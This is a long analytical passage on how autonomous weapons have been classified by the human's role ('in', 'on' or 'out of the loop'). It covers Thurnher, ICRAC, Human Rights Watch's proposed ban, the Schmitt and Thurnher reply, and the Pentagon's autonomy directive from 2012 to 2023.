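Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer on the faculty of the Naval War College, also thought that autonomous weapons could be lawful. In *No One at the Controls*, Thurnher (2012) gave much the same military reasons for them as the Air Force. The article was circulating on a mailing list by 26 October 2012, more than three weeks before Human Rights Watch published its report, so it was not a reply to that report.

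Thurnher saw little difficulty in robots following most of the rules of war. He argued that a robot could restrict itself to valid military targets if commanders told it what those were. It could recognise uniforms and hold its fire when nobody wore one, as Arkin had suggested. With ordinary ammunition, it would cause no more unnecessary suffering than other weapons. He found proportionality harder, because the traditional test is what a reasonable commander would have decided, and he admitted that it was unclear whether a computer's judgment could meet it.

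His workaround was to have the commander make part of the judgment beforehand. Suppose a commander sets a limit of two civilian deaths. If the robot estimates one death, it may fire on its own, and if it estimates three, it has to ask a human. The robot then only needs to estimate a number. But a fixed limit ignores the military value of the target. Two civilian deaths might be lawful if the strike destroys a missile launcher that is about to fire, but plainly excessive if it kills a single sentry.

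The limit therefore works only if the commander has a good idea of what the robot will attack, and Thurnher's other restrictions would help with that. He thought these robots were best suited to places with few civilians, such as underwater or the demilitarised zone in Korea, and to high-intensity wars against a declared enemy force. He advised commanders to avoid them in counterinsurgency, where fighters and civilians mix. Counterinsurgency made up much of the United States' fighting in 2012.

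Some critics objected that nobody would answer for a robot's mistakes. Thurnher replied that the law does not require an individual culprit, and that the state would be responsible, as it would be if a sophisticated mine malfunctioned and injured a civilian. This may be a correct reading of the law, but it does not satisfy people who think a particular person should answer for a killing.

Thurnher wanted commanders to be able to recall a robot or shut it down immediately. When a robot requested guidance, he wanted the human to have a clear picture of the situation, because an operator who was a "rubber stamp" would not provide effective oversight. This requirement addresses automation bias more seriously than a bare promise of human approval does. But he also valued these robots because they could strike after an enemy had cut the link, when commanders could no longer recall them or shut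 them down. The Air Force's override had the same problem. Thurnher did not explain how commanders should choose between keeping that control and letting a robot strike without a link.

He used "man in the loop" to describe American practice at the time, which he thought was too expensive to keep for every unmanned system. His own robot does not fit a single loop category, because it attacks by itself below the casualty limit, perhaps with someone watching, and waits for a command above it.

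### The first calls for international limits

Sharkey complained in Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario* that countries were building military robots with "absolutely no international discussion". He and his three co-founders set up ICRAC in September 2009 to start that discussion. According to Moral Machines' *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry?* (2009), they feared that the principle of keeping a "man in the loop" would erode.

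ICRAC's founders held that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. They also wanted governments to discuss whether robots would make wars easier to start, and to consider banning robotic weapons in space and nuclear weapons on unmanned systems. Their mission statement uses "man in the loop" as a label for remotely controlled weapons. The Berlin statement of October 2010 calls the same weapons "tele-operated" and does not mention the loop. Its 21 named signatories wanted limits on the range, payload, endurance and number of such weapons.

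The signatories held that no machine should decide to use force, but they allowed exceptions where armed forces have long used automation, or where there is a compelling need to protect human life from an immediate threat. A gun like Phalanx, which protects a ship's crew, might therefore qualify. They rejected the claim that robots must be free to use force to defend themselves, which would have closed off one of the exceptions Singer described. They accepted that their rule might make robots less effective in combat, especially against each other, and they welcomed that.

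In August 2010 Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the subject in a report to the General Assembly. He wrote that human rights organisations had almost entirely neglected it. He thought they lacked the technical expertise, and that anything resembling science fiction seemed out of place in a human rights report. He also saw a divide between rich countries, which could afford to develop the technology, and poorer ones, which would suffer many of its harmful effects.

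Alston described "man in the loop" as military terminology for weapons whose operators choose the target and fire. He then repeated, almost word for word, the Air Force's sentence about humans moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". He used both terms without questioning them.

Alston's examples show how easily weapons can be mislabeled. He listed the Israeli Harpy, along with the Predator and the Reaper, as a weapon with a man in the loop. But the Harpy is a drone that searches an area for radar transmitters and dives onto one without a further command, and later writers often cite it as a rare example of a weapon that finds its own target. He also wrote that nobody had yet used armed robots against targets on more than a semi-automated basis. That is hard to reconcile with Singer's account of C-RAM, unless incoming rockets do not count as targets.

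Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, presented the report in October and, according to Reuters (2010), called on the United Nations to set up a panel on the ethics and legality of unmanned weapons. ICRAC waited longer for the discussion it wanted. Sharkey (2014) declared the first part of the founders' mission complete in May 2014, in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*.

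### Which loop, and which part of it

Marra and McNeil thought the debate's language was too imprecise to be useful. They traced "the loop" to the OODA cycle and pointed out that a machine repeats this cycle dozens or even thousands of times in a mission. One cycle might end in a left turn and another in a missile launch. Whether a human is in the loop therefore has no single answer for a whole weapon, or even a whole flight.

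They preferred to measure autonomy by how often the machine needs an operator, how well it copes with unfamiliar surroundings and how freely it can change its plan. They also borrowed the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of how a person and a computer can share a decision. The last column below gives the closest loop term for a decision to fire, and is not part of Sheridan's scale.

| Level | What the computer does | Closest loop term |
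|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | In the loop |
| 2–4 | Suggests a full set of options, a few options or a single one | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Out of the loop for this shot |
| 8–9 | Acts, then informs the human only if asked, or only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
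| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Out of the loop |

Level 7 is hard to classify because a person who learns about a shot after it happens cannot prevent it but may be able to stop the next one. The Air Force planners would probably have counted that person as on the loop.

The scale lets lawmakers write more precise rules. For example, Marra and McNeil suggested that a rule could let a machine move through empty space on its own but not operate above level 5 when shooting, even if it were technically able to. Another rule could require a drone to observe for longer if its first scan suggests that children may be present. Lawmakers who care mainly about accuracy might demand long observation and high confidence, while those who care mainly about accountability might let the machine make even decisions to kill, as long as a particular person answers for its errors.

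This is more useful than arguing about whether humans are in or out of the loop, but it does not solve the earlier problems. C-RAM, as Singer described it, operates at level 6, so a limit at level 5 would stop the gun from firing in time unless lawmakers made an exception. The same limit would have allowed the Vincennes to fire, because its crew approved the shot. Sheridan's levels describe who has the authority to decide, but not whether that person has the time or confidence to disagree.

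### The first list of all three terms

It is uncertain who first used all three terms to classify weapons. Each term was in use before 2012, and the legal scholar Markus Wagner had put "Taking Humans Out of the Loop" in the title of a 2011 article. Sharkey came close in 2010, when he described American plans as a staged move from man in the loop to man on the loop to full autonomy, but he did not call the last stage "out of the loop".

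Marra and McNeil used all three names in the first version of their paper, dated 1 May 2012. Anderson (2012) published the abstract five days later in *Understanding 'The Loop'*. In it, Marra and McNeil ask whether humans should stay in or on the loop and what it means to be out of it. This is the earliest example found so far, but the two writers were asking questions about terms they found confusing, not classifying weapons. When Human Rights Watch published its definitions that November, it described robotic weapons as "often divided into three categories", which suggests that its researchers thought they were using an existing scheme.

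## Human Rights Watch's three categories and the ban built on them

Human Rights Watch called its three categories a common way to divide robotic weapons but did not cite anyone who had used them. *Losing Humanity* has more than 180 footnotes, but none are attached to the list of categories. Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher who also taught at the Harvard clinic, wrote the report with help from two of the clinic's students. Noel Sharkey reviewed its technical content.

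Human Rights Watch sorted robots into three categories by the human's role in selecting targets and delivering force. An in-the-loop robot does both only on a human command. An on-the-loop robot does both under an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop robot can do both "without any human input or interaction". "Robot" here covers everything from a remotely piloted drone to a weapon that needs no operator.

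It is unclear whether the categories describe what a weapon can do or how an army uses it. If they describe capability, a sentry gun with an automatic mode counts as an out-of-the-loop weapon even if soldiers never switch that mode on. But Human Rights Watch mostly sorted weapons by how armies were using them at the time.

### How three categories became two

Human Rights Watch wanted to ban "fully autonomous weapons", a term it used for every out-of-the-loop weapon and for any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. The ban therefore sorts weapons into only two groups, with some on-the-loop weapons in each.

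Without this step, a government could have avoided the ban by giving someone a stop button but no time to press it. Human Rights Watch supported the step with a footnote citing Thurnher's demand for a real override. Thurnher favoured autonomous weapons, but he and Human Rights Watch agreed that a nominal supervisor is of little use.

Human Rights Watch gave two examples of supervision that is too weak. A person may not have enough time to override the computer's decision to fire, or a single operator may be unable to keep track of dozens of aircraft. It did not specify how much time would be enough or how many aircraft would be too many, and left the exact limit to further study.

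The line is hard to draw because it depends on staffing as well as on the weapon. Suppose one person supervises forty armed drones, and each drone proposes an attack every ten minutes. The supervisor receives four proposals a minute and has fifteen seconds to check each one. With four drones, the supervisor has two and a half minutes. The ban might cover the first arrangement but not the second, even though the drones are identical.

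An inspector can recognise a landmine by examining it, but could not tell from these drones alone whether they were illegal. This is a particular problem for a ban on development and production, because a manufacturer may not know how many operators the buyer will assign. A treaty could address this by setting a minimum time for each decision or a maximum number of aircraft per person, but Human Rights Watch had not yet proposed such limits.

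Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two law professors who opposed the ban, expected automation to advance in small steps and doubted that anyone could find a clear break between human and machine control. Tom Malinowski, Human Rights Watch's Washington director, replied in a post that Anderson and Waxman (2012) published as *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems*. He was sure that the US military understood the difference between a person and a machine making a life-or-death decision. That is probably true when the difference is clear, but it is unclear in the case of the supervisor with fifteen seconds.

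*Rage Against the Machines* (2012), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, two days after Human Rights Watch's report, mistakenly described the proposed treaty as a ban on both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons. Such a ban would have included weapons whose operators had plenty of time to intervene.

### Drones, sentries and swarms

Human Rights Watch described several existing weapons and prototypes to show where the technology was heading. The last column of this table applies the group's test for the ban to five of them.

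| System | What a person did in 2012 | Loop category | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and Reaper | Decided whether to fire | In the loop | No |
| SGR-1 sentry gun | Decided whether to fire, from a command centre | In the loop | Only if it fired in an automatic mode |
| X-47B aircraft | Started and monitored a programmed flight | On the loop, for flying | No, because it was unarmed |
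| SWARMS drones | Directed the whole group at once | On the loop | Yes, if someone armed them and one operator could not keep up |
| Harpy | Launched it towards a patrol area | Probably out of the loop | Probably |

South Korea installed SGR-1 sentry guns, which cost $200,000 each, along the Demilitarized Zone for testing in 2010. Their heat and motion sensors can detect a person about three kilometres away by day and half that far at night. Soldiers in a command centre can then talk to the person and decide whether to fire a machine gun or a grenade launcher.

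This puts a human in the loop, but in 2007 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that the robot also had an automatic mode in which it could make the decision itself. Sharkey told Human Rights Watch that the South Korean government had at first made similar statements, then changed its public position and removed the statements from its websites. If the mode existed, soldiers could have moved the SGR-1 from the first category to the second or third by changing a setting.

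The X-47B was an experimental US Navy jet designed to take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. Its operator started the mission with mouse clicks and then monitored the flight. Human Rights Watch described this operator as on the loop, although its own definition of the term covers selecting targets and delivering force, and the prototype carried no weapons. A later version could have carried bombs in its two weapons bays and flown itself the same way while a person still approved every bomb. Marra and McNeil had warned about this confusion six months earlier, pointing out that a person can be in the loop for one decision and out of it for another.

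The composite class matters most for SWARMS, a project to make many small aircraft fly as a coordinated group. In tests in August 2012, one operator commanded a swarm with a laptop and a military radio. Because the operator could override the aircraft, an armed version would count as on the loop. But Human Rights Watch reported that many experts thought one person could not effectively oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft, so a swarm could become a "de facto out-of-the-loop weapon". The designers had built SWARMS to gather intelligence, so this was a prediction about a possible later use. It had some support in the Air Force's Flight Plan, which described a single pilot directing a swarm.

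The Harpy, an Israeli drone, is the weapon hardest to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's claim that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Human Rights Watch listed it among the weapons that kept a human in or on the loop, and concluded that humans still controlled the decision to use lethal force in all of them. But its description of how the Harpy finds and destroys a radar does not mention a human command. Sharkey objected that the Harpy could not tell an anti-aircraft radar from one that the enemy had placed on a school, which would make little sense as an objection if a person checked each target first. By Human Rights Watch's definitions, the Harpy was probably an out-of-the-loop weapon that armies already owned.

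### The exemption for automatic defences

Human Rights Watch did not count Phalanx, C-RAM and similar guns as fully autonomous weapons, although it doubted that anyone supervised them effectively. It quoted Singer on the half-second veto and wrote that human involvement in these systems, "when it exists at all", means accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. Germany's Mantis gun can fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away. An operator monitors the process, but Human Rights Watch could not find out whether the operator could stop it.

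These guns seem to fall under the ban if it covers any weapon that leaves people too little time to override it. Human Rights Watch kept them outside the ban by classifying them as automatic rather than autonomous, but it still wanted them studied further.

The distinction between automatic and autonomous machines comes from Sharkey, but Phalanx has little in common with his example of an automatic machine, a car-painting arm. The arm can repeat the same movements for every car, while Phalanx has to find a missile by radar and aim its gun at it from a moving ship. That is closer to Sharkey's autonomous robot, which uses its sensors to cope with an unstructured setting.

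The label is defensible because few kinds of object fly fast and low towards a warship, so a program that checks speed and altitude has little to interpret. In that sense the open sea is a structured setting. It is less structured near a busy air route, and Human Rights Watch itself cited the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner as a reason for great care with automatic defences.

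Human Rights Watch also considered these guns less dangerous because they are stationary and defensive. A fixed gun can harm only what is within its range, but Phalanx moves with its ship. The SGR-1 is also stationary and defensive, yet Human Rights Watch thought a fully autonomous version would threaten civilians more than guns like Phalanx do, because it can target people.

The gun's target is a much better reason for the exemption. A rocket cannot be a civilian or surrender, so shooting one down does not require the judgments that Sharkey thought impossible for a machine. Falling fragments still put people on the ground at risk, and the gun may mistake something else for a rocket. This reason also does not cover everything Phalanx does, because it can fire at aircraft, and newer models can defend against helicopters and small gunboats, which have people aboard.

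Malinowski soon described the exemption in a reply to Benjamin Wittes, editor of the national security law website Lawfare, who had attacked the ban in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans* (Wittes, 2012). One of Wittes's examples was Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets. He asked whether it might protect civilians better without a human operator if the operator only slowed it down. Malinowski answered that Human Rights Watch had not argued for banning systems that fire on unmanned objects such as incoming missiles, and that the debate was about robots that decide to launch attacks that kill people.

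Wittes published this answer with his own reply in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems* (Wittes, 2012). He welcomed the exemption but could not find it in the recommendation, which covers any weapon whose operator has too little time to override it. He was mostly right, although the recommendation refers to "lethal force", which could exempt a gun that shoots only at rockets.

Malinowski's rule still improves on the distinction between automatic and autonomous weapons. It explains why C-RAM might be acceptable even if its operator has no real control, and it is easier to apply. For example, a navy could let Phalanx fire at missiles by itself but require a human command before it fired at a helicopter.

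### Why Human Rights Watch wanted a ban

The legal case for the ban largely follows Sharkey's arguments about distinction and proportionality. To illustrate distinction, Human Rights Watch described a frightened mother who runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand what was happening, while a robot might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. To illustrate proportionality, it described an autonomous aircraft that correctly identifies an enemy leader in a city. The aircraft would have to track the traffic, perhaps including a school bus, and decide how many civilian deaths killing this leader would justify at this point in the war.

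Human Rights Watch added that soldiers sometimes show mercy and may refuse to fire on their own people, so a dictator would find robots more reliable. It also feared that leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops were not at risk.

Human Rights Watch considered who could be held accountable if a robot killed someone unlawfully. A commander could be liable for recklessly deploying a robot while knowing what it might do, but not if the commander had no way to predict its behaviour. The programmer could not foresee every decision and would not have intended the crime. Victims could sue the manufacturer only in a civil court, probably a foreign one, and many could not afford to. Punishing the robot would achieve nothing. This reasoning about accountability helps explain why Human Rights Watch included some on-the-loop weapons in the ban, since it would be hard to blame an operator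 who had only half a second to object.

### Schmitt and Thurnher's reply

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, replied in February 2013 with *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt 2013), which called much of the Human Rights Watch report factually or legally wrong. In May he and Thurnher published a longer version, "Out of the Loop". The report had quoted both men.

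Human Rights Watch wanted to ban on-the-loop weapons whose supervision was ineffective. Schmitt and Thurnher oversimplified this position when they wrote that it had not suggested banning human-supervised systems such as Aegis and Patriot. They considered a weapon fully autonomous if it could identify, target and attack without a human, and thought supervised systems differed only in that a person who could override them was carefully monitoring them. The Patriot crews who shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 were monitoring their systems but had only seconds to decide. CNAS had made the opposite mistake by describing the ban as covering every on-the-loop weapon.

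The joint article's argument about the automatic defences is stronger. In February, Schmitt had written that Human Rights Watch did not examine these systems, although it had given them their own section. The joint article drops that claim and describes them as autonomous systems that happen to be fixed and purely defensive, which is a more natural description of Phalanx than a comparison with a painting arm.

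The main legal objection is that Human Rights Watch confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used it unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy soldiers, while a rifle is a lawful weapon that becomes unlawful to use when the target is a civilian. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that even a robot that cannot recognise civilians is lawful in itself if there are places where it can fight without endangering them. Their examples were tank formations in remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. A robot intended for cities, however, would be unlawful in itself if it could not tell fighters from civilians.

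This is a good answer to the claim that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with the law, because most of Human Rights Watch's examples come from places full of civilians. It is a weaker answer to the proposal for a treaty, because governments can agree to ban a weapon that has some lawful uses, as many did with anti-personnel landmines.

On proportionality, Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that machines were unlikely to judge the military value of a strike on their own soon. A commander would do this beforehand by setting a limit on civilian deaths for each type of target. In an intense war, for example, the limit for destroying a tank might be one. Operators could change the limit by radio during the mission, and future software might raise it automatically if the robot found a concentration of tanks. This improves on the single fixed limit in Thurnher's 2012 article, which did not account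 for the target's value.

They also recognised a weakness in deciding beforehand. Civilians move around, so the longer a robot operates after a person last set its limits, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not expect, and the harder it is to call the decision to use it reasonable. A robot that searches for an hour is therefore much easier to justify than one that patrols for a month, even if both run the same program.

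Schmitt and Thurnher thought that critics had overlooked another rule, which requires attackers to choose the weapon likely to harm civilians least, if it achieves the same military result without much more risk to themselves. This rule would already make it illegal to send a robot when a piloted drone could do the job with fewer civilian deaths. A ban would force attackers to use the more harmful weapon whenever the robot would kill fewer civilians. That objection to a ban matters only if robots turn out to be better than people at some kinds of attack, which nobody had shown in 2013.

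Schmitt and Thurnher could at least show that people make terrible mistakes. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. They also used the Vincennes, but for the opposite purpose from Singer. He had emphasised the misleading fighter icon on the ship's display, while Schmitt and Thurnher pointed out that the ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing when the crew believed it was descending to attack. Both accounts can be true, so the case does not show whether people or computers are more reliable.

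On accountability, Schmitt and Thurnher argued that someone always programs the robot and someone decides to launch it. An operator who sends a robot that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded town commits a war crime, and so does the commander who orders it. Human Rights Watch had already accepted that a reckless commander could be liable. The disagreement is about a careful commander whose robot does something nobody foresaw, and Schmitt and Thurnher did not explain who would be guilty in that case. The same gap exists when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but Human Rights Watch expected robots to behave unpredictably much more often than missiles malfunction.

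Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that humans are "never really 'out of the loop'", because people choose a robot's limits and decide where and when to use it. This is true, but the term then can't be used to tell weapons apart, since even a landmine has a human in the loop if deciding where to bury it counts.

### How Human Rights Watch answered its critics

Malinowski had already responded to much of this argument in January 2013, after Wittes made a similar one. In *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots*, a post published by Wittes (2013), Malinowski accepted that fully autonomous robots could sometimes use force lawfully, certainly against things and in some cases against people. But he thought it would be very hard to write rules that allowed only those cases. A robot with orders to attack anyone in enemy uniform might meet children wearing jackets they had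 taken from dead soldiers. If the enemy switched from tanks to pickup trucks, civilians might be fleeing in the same kind of truck.

He preferred a simpler rule that would prohibit lethal force unless there was a "man in the loop". His argument is better than the one in *Losing Humanity* because it requires only that governments would find a ban easier to write and enforce than a long list of permitted uses, not that robots would always break the law.

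But Malinowski's rule differs from the ban that Human Rights Watch had proposed two months earlier, which covered on-the-loop weapons only if they had too little human supervision. His rule would prohibit every on-the-loop weapon that attacks people, even if the supervisor had ten minutes to stop each shot. Nobody would have to decide how much supervision is enough, but the rule would also prohibit weapons that people supervise well.

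The two sides also disagreed about the precedent set by the ban on blinding lasers. Malinowski pointed out that governments had banned these weapons even though the underlying technology had acceptable civilian uses. Schmitt and Thurnher called it the only modern ban on a weapon that no army had yet fielded, and thought armies had given up little by accepting it, because lasers that blind people temporarily can usually serve the same purpose. Armies expected far more from autonomous weapons, so they would give up much more under a ban.

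Wittes had also described a robot that does not fit clearly into any of the categories. In his example, officials have targeted a terrorist leader who surrounds himself with civilians. A small, quiet robot hovers nearby and waits until it can kill him without hurting anyone else. Malinowski accepted that such a strike might be lawful even if it killed civilians, but doubted that people would be comfortable letting a computer weigh their lives. The robot arguably has a human in the loop because it attacks only on a person's order, but nobody approves the moment of the attack. Human Rights Watch's definitions do not specify how recent or detailed a human command has to be.

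The organisation's later wording partly filled this gap. Human Rights Watch (2014) described fully autonomous weapons as able to select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement". Its *Making the Case* (2016) used the phrase "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". The last three words matter most, because they rule out the argument that programming and launching a robot keeps a human in the loop for everything it does afterwards. Governments would still have to decide how much time and information a supervisor needs for control to be "meaningful".

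## The Pentagon directive: classes defined by who selects the target

The Department of Defense policy that Ashton Carter signed on 21 November 2012 classified weapons by who or what chooses the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target, and autonomous if the weapon can choose it.

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, on crewed and unmanned vehicles, in every part of the department. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and mines. Mines might otherwise have counted as autonomous weapons, since they go off without anyone choosing the victim.

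### Two main classes and a subclass

The central term in the directive's glossary is "target selection", which means determining that a particular target, or a specific group of targets, "is to be engaged". For the drone crew watching the truck, selection is the decision to attack it. The glossary uses this idea to define three kinds of weapon:

- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, is meant to engage only targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected.
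- An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The directive's three classes overlap. Every human-supervised weapon is also an autonomous weapon, because it can choose a target and fire without waiting for anyone. The directive has no name for the other autonomous weapons, which operators cannot stop in time.

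The definition of supervision sets no minimum time for the operator to react, and it allows for some damage before the operator stops the weapon. A weapon whose operator could prevent the second shot but not the first might still qualify as supervised, depending on what the first shot hit.

The two main classes also rest on different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if people *intend* it to attack only what an operator has selected. A gun with an automatic mode that soldiers never plan to use is therefore autonomous by the first test and semi-autonomous by the second, a conflict the 2012 text does not resolve.

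### How much a semi-autonomous weapon can do

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and guide the munition at the end of its flight. But a person must keep control over the decision to select individual targets or specific groups of targets.

Suppose software finds three trucks with rocket launchers and shows them to a drone crew, which selects all three as targets. The software then ranks the trucks, waits until the most dangerous one has left a village, fires a missile and guides it to the truck. The weapon is still semi-autonomous because the crew selected the targets, even though nobody chose their order or the moment of the attack. Wittes's hovering robot is probably semi-autonomous too, because officials selected the terrorist leader and the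 robot only times the shot.

The class also includes some "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody controls after launch, so the crew can turn to other tasks while the missile homes in on its target. Some of these missiles lock on only after launch, when a seeker switches on and searches the area ahead, which the directive calls the "acquisition basket". If another tank has driven into the basket, the missile may hit that tank instead of the intended one.

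Crews reduce this risk through tactics such as firing from close range or waiting until other vehicles have moved away. If a missile flies for a minute before its seeker switches on, a tank driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 700 metres in that time, so the crew has to predict where the tank will be and judge what else might be there. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if it relies on procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only selected targets.

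This is a sensible way to treat missiles that armed forces already had, but it makes a weapon's class depend on how crews use it. If a crew fired the same missile into a valley hoping it would find a tank, the missile would arguably be selecting its own target. The directive gives no figure for how high the probability has to be. The 2012 text also did not define a "specific target group", so an officer could have argued that "any tanks in that valley" were a group a person had selected.

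### Ordinary acquisition or senior approval

Paragraph 4.c lists the weapons that can go through the Pentagon's ordinary process for developing and buying equipment, and paragraph 4.d covers the rest. A programme manager can read the two paragraphs as a series of questions:

1. Is the weapon semi-autonomous? If so, it takes the ordinary route, whether or not it is lethal. If it is on an unmanned vehicle, its designers must also make sure that it will not start choosing its own targets when the link to its operator weakens or fails.
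2. Is it a human-supervised autonomous weapon for the local defence of a manned base, or of the crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle that carries it? If so, it takes the ordinary route, provided that it intercepts attacks that leave very little time or arrive in overwhelming numbers, and that it never selects humans as targets.
3. Is it an autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of electronic jamming, against equipment? If so, it takes the ordinary route.
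4. If the answer to all three questions is no, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and again before fielding: the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

The table applies these questions to some invented proposals.

| Proposed weapon | Class | Route in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone whose crew selects every truck it attacks | Semi-autonomous | Ordinary |
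| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | Human-supervised autonomous | Ordinary |
| The same gun on a ship with nobody aboard | Human-supervised autonomous | Senior approval |
| Jammer that picks out enemy radars by itself | Autonomous | Ordinary |
| Drone that patrols an area and bombs any enemy radar it finds | Autonomous | Senior approval |
| Supervised sentry gun that selects people as targets | Human-supervised autonomous | Senior approval |

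The sentry gun needs senior approval even though someone is watching it, because supervised weapons are exempt only for certain defensive uses. Question 4 leads to a review of the gun, and the three officials could approve it.

Commanders in the field also need specific approval from senior officials to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. A commander who wanted to set the ship's gun to select people on a nearby beach as targets would need this approval, even though the gun had originally gone through ordinary acquisition.

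The rule about failed links clarifies a point that the Air Force's Flight Plan had left to future leaders. A semi-autonomous drone that has lost contact may still attack a truck its operator selected earlier, but it may not select another. The Air Force could still propose a drone that selects new targets without a link, but it would be an autonomous weapon and need senior approval.

### What the senior officials check, and what they can waive

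Before development, the three officials must ensure that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that applies to every weapon the directive covers. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended or, if it cannot, stop or request more human input. The officials check that the design limits the risk of failures and of someone else taking control, that the developers have a realistic plan for testing, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

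Before fielding, the officials need evidence of how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it; a plan for testing is no longer enough. They also check the training, the final legal review, and whether operators can readily understand the controls. Engineers have to retest the weapon after later changes, because a software update that improves tracking could also break a safety feature.

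Most of these checks also apply in some form to weapons that take the ordinary route, which still need testing, training and a legal review. The senior route mainly changes who decides whether a weapon passes. The directive sets no acceptable error rate, and a single rate would make little sense for both a radar jammer and an armed drone. But this leaves a lot to the three officials' judgment, and outsiders can't tell from the text how reliable a weapon has to be.

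In cases of urgent military need, the three officials could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review's requirements, including the usual checks on reliability and training, but not the legal review. The waiver clause applied only to the senior review and did not mention the general policy on human judgment, which is in a different part of the directive.

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a news site, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The site pointed out that this could mean either that no programme had met the conditions for a review or that those that did had received waivers. The first explanation is plausible because the semi-autonomous class is so broad and the most familiar automatic defences have their own exemption, but the spokesperson's statement does not rule out waivers.

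### The 2017 change and the 2023 reissue

The 2012 text required officials to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. Otherwise it would expire on 21 November 2022. On 8 May 2017 the Department of Defense issued a revised text and described the changes as administrative updates to titles and references. The revision also removed the expiry clause, which had more practical effect than those updates. It left the definitions, exemptions and waiver unchanged.

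The directive then became outdated because the Pentagon split the job of one of the two approving under secretaries between two new posts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted this change in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. It wanted an update but saw no need for a broad rewrite.

Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new version on 25 January 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), a commentary by the former official who led the group that drafted the original, describes it as the first major update since 2012. The department's news service reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) that the core of the policy was unchanged, and that the directive was updated because of new technology, reorganisation and a different security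 environment.

Misunderstanding of the policy was another reason for the update. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, wanted people inside and outside the department to understand it the same way, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023). A former official from that office later wrote in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had thought autonomous weapons were prohibited.

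The Department of Defense's most visible change in the 2023 text was to replace "human operator" with "operator" and "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised". The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the change does not let software supervise a weapon.

The new definition of a "specific target group" matters more. It requires a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. An officer can therefore no longer argue that a person has selected "any tanks in that valley" unless the phrase refers to a formation that someone has identified.

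The department also changed its definition of target selection from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged to the "identification" of a target for engagement. The older word was clearer, since a semi-autonomous weapon may also "identify" potential targets. The change probably has little effect, because the operator must still control the decision to select.

The revised exemptions deal better with the gun that has an unused automatic mode. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A gun with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes therefore needs senior approval unless its autonomous use falls under another exemption. The rule about failed links is gone, but a drone intended to start choosing targets when it lost contact would have an autonomous mode, so it could not use the semi-autonomous exemption.

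Other changes exempt more weapons from senior approval. A supervised weapon can now defend a base or crewed ship from elsewhere on a network, and a new exemption covers the defence of drones and unmanned vessels on operations. The gun on an unmanned ship, which needed senior approval in 2012, could therefore now be exempt.

These supervised defences may select only "materiel targets", a phrase that replaced the ban on selecting humans. Neither version states how its limit applies to an attacking aircraft with a pilot inside, but the new wording makes it easier to argue that the aircraft is the target and that the exemption applies.

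For weapons that still need senior approval, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced the Chairman. The Under Secretary for Policy takes part before development, with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists, supports these officials and can advise a military service on whether its weapon needs a review. The department also added a flow chart of the procedure.

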